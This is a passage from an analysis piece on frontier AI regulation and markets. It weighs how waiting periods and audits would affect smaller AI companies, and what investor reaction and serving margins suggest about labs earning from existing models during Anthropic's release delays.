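The effect on smaller rivals would depend on the rule. A waiting period mostly slows companies at the frontier, so it could help those behind catch up. Audits favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. If audits cost, for illustration, $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Congress could limit this advantage by requiring audits only of companies that train the most capable models. A rule could be useful even if the leading companies had selfish motives for supporting it, but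 they are a good reason to have someone else write it.

### Would existing models keep earning?

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his second essay, but the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy it, so it is hard to know how much the essay contributed. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in its listing, while OpenAI has put off its own until next year. Any company that relies on selling shares to pay for chips has to persuade investors that slower progress won't ruin its sales.

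Anthropic's wide margin on serving customers gives some support to Maya Mikhailov's argument that laboratories can earn well from the models they already have. But the delays of 2026 hardly test her view, because neither company had to rely on old models for long. Only seven weeks passed between Anthropic's launches in September and November, and OpenAI had a cheaper and better Astra on sale by mid-November. Anthropic's hold on general releases may provide a better test if it lasts well into 2027, since Google and OpenAI would then be selling newer models to the same customers. Even that would show only what happens to a company that stops while its rivals continue.
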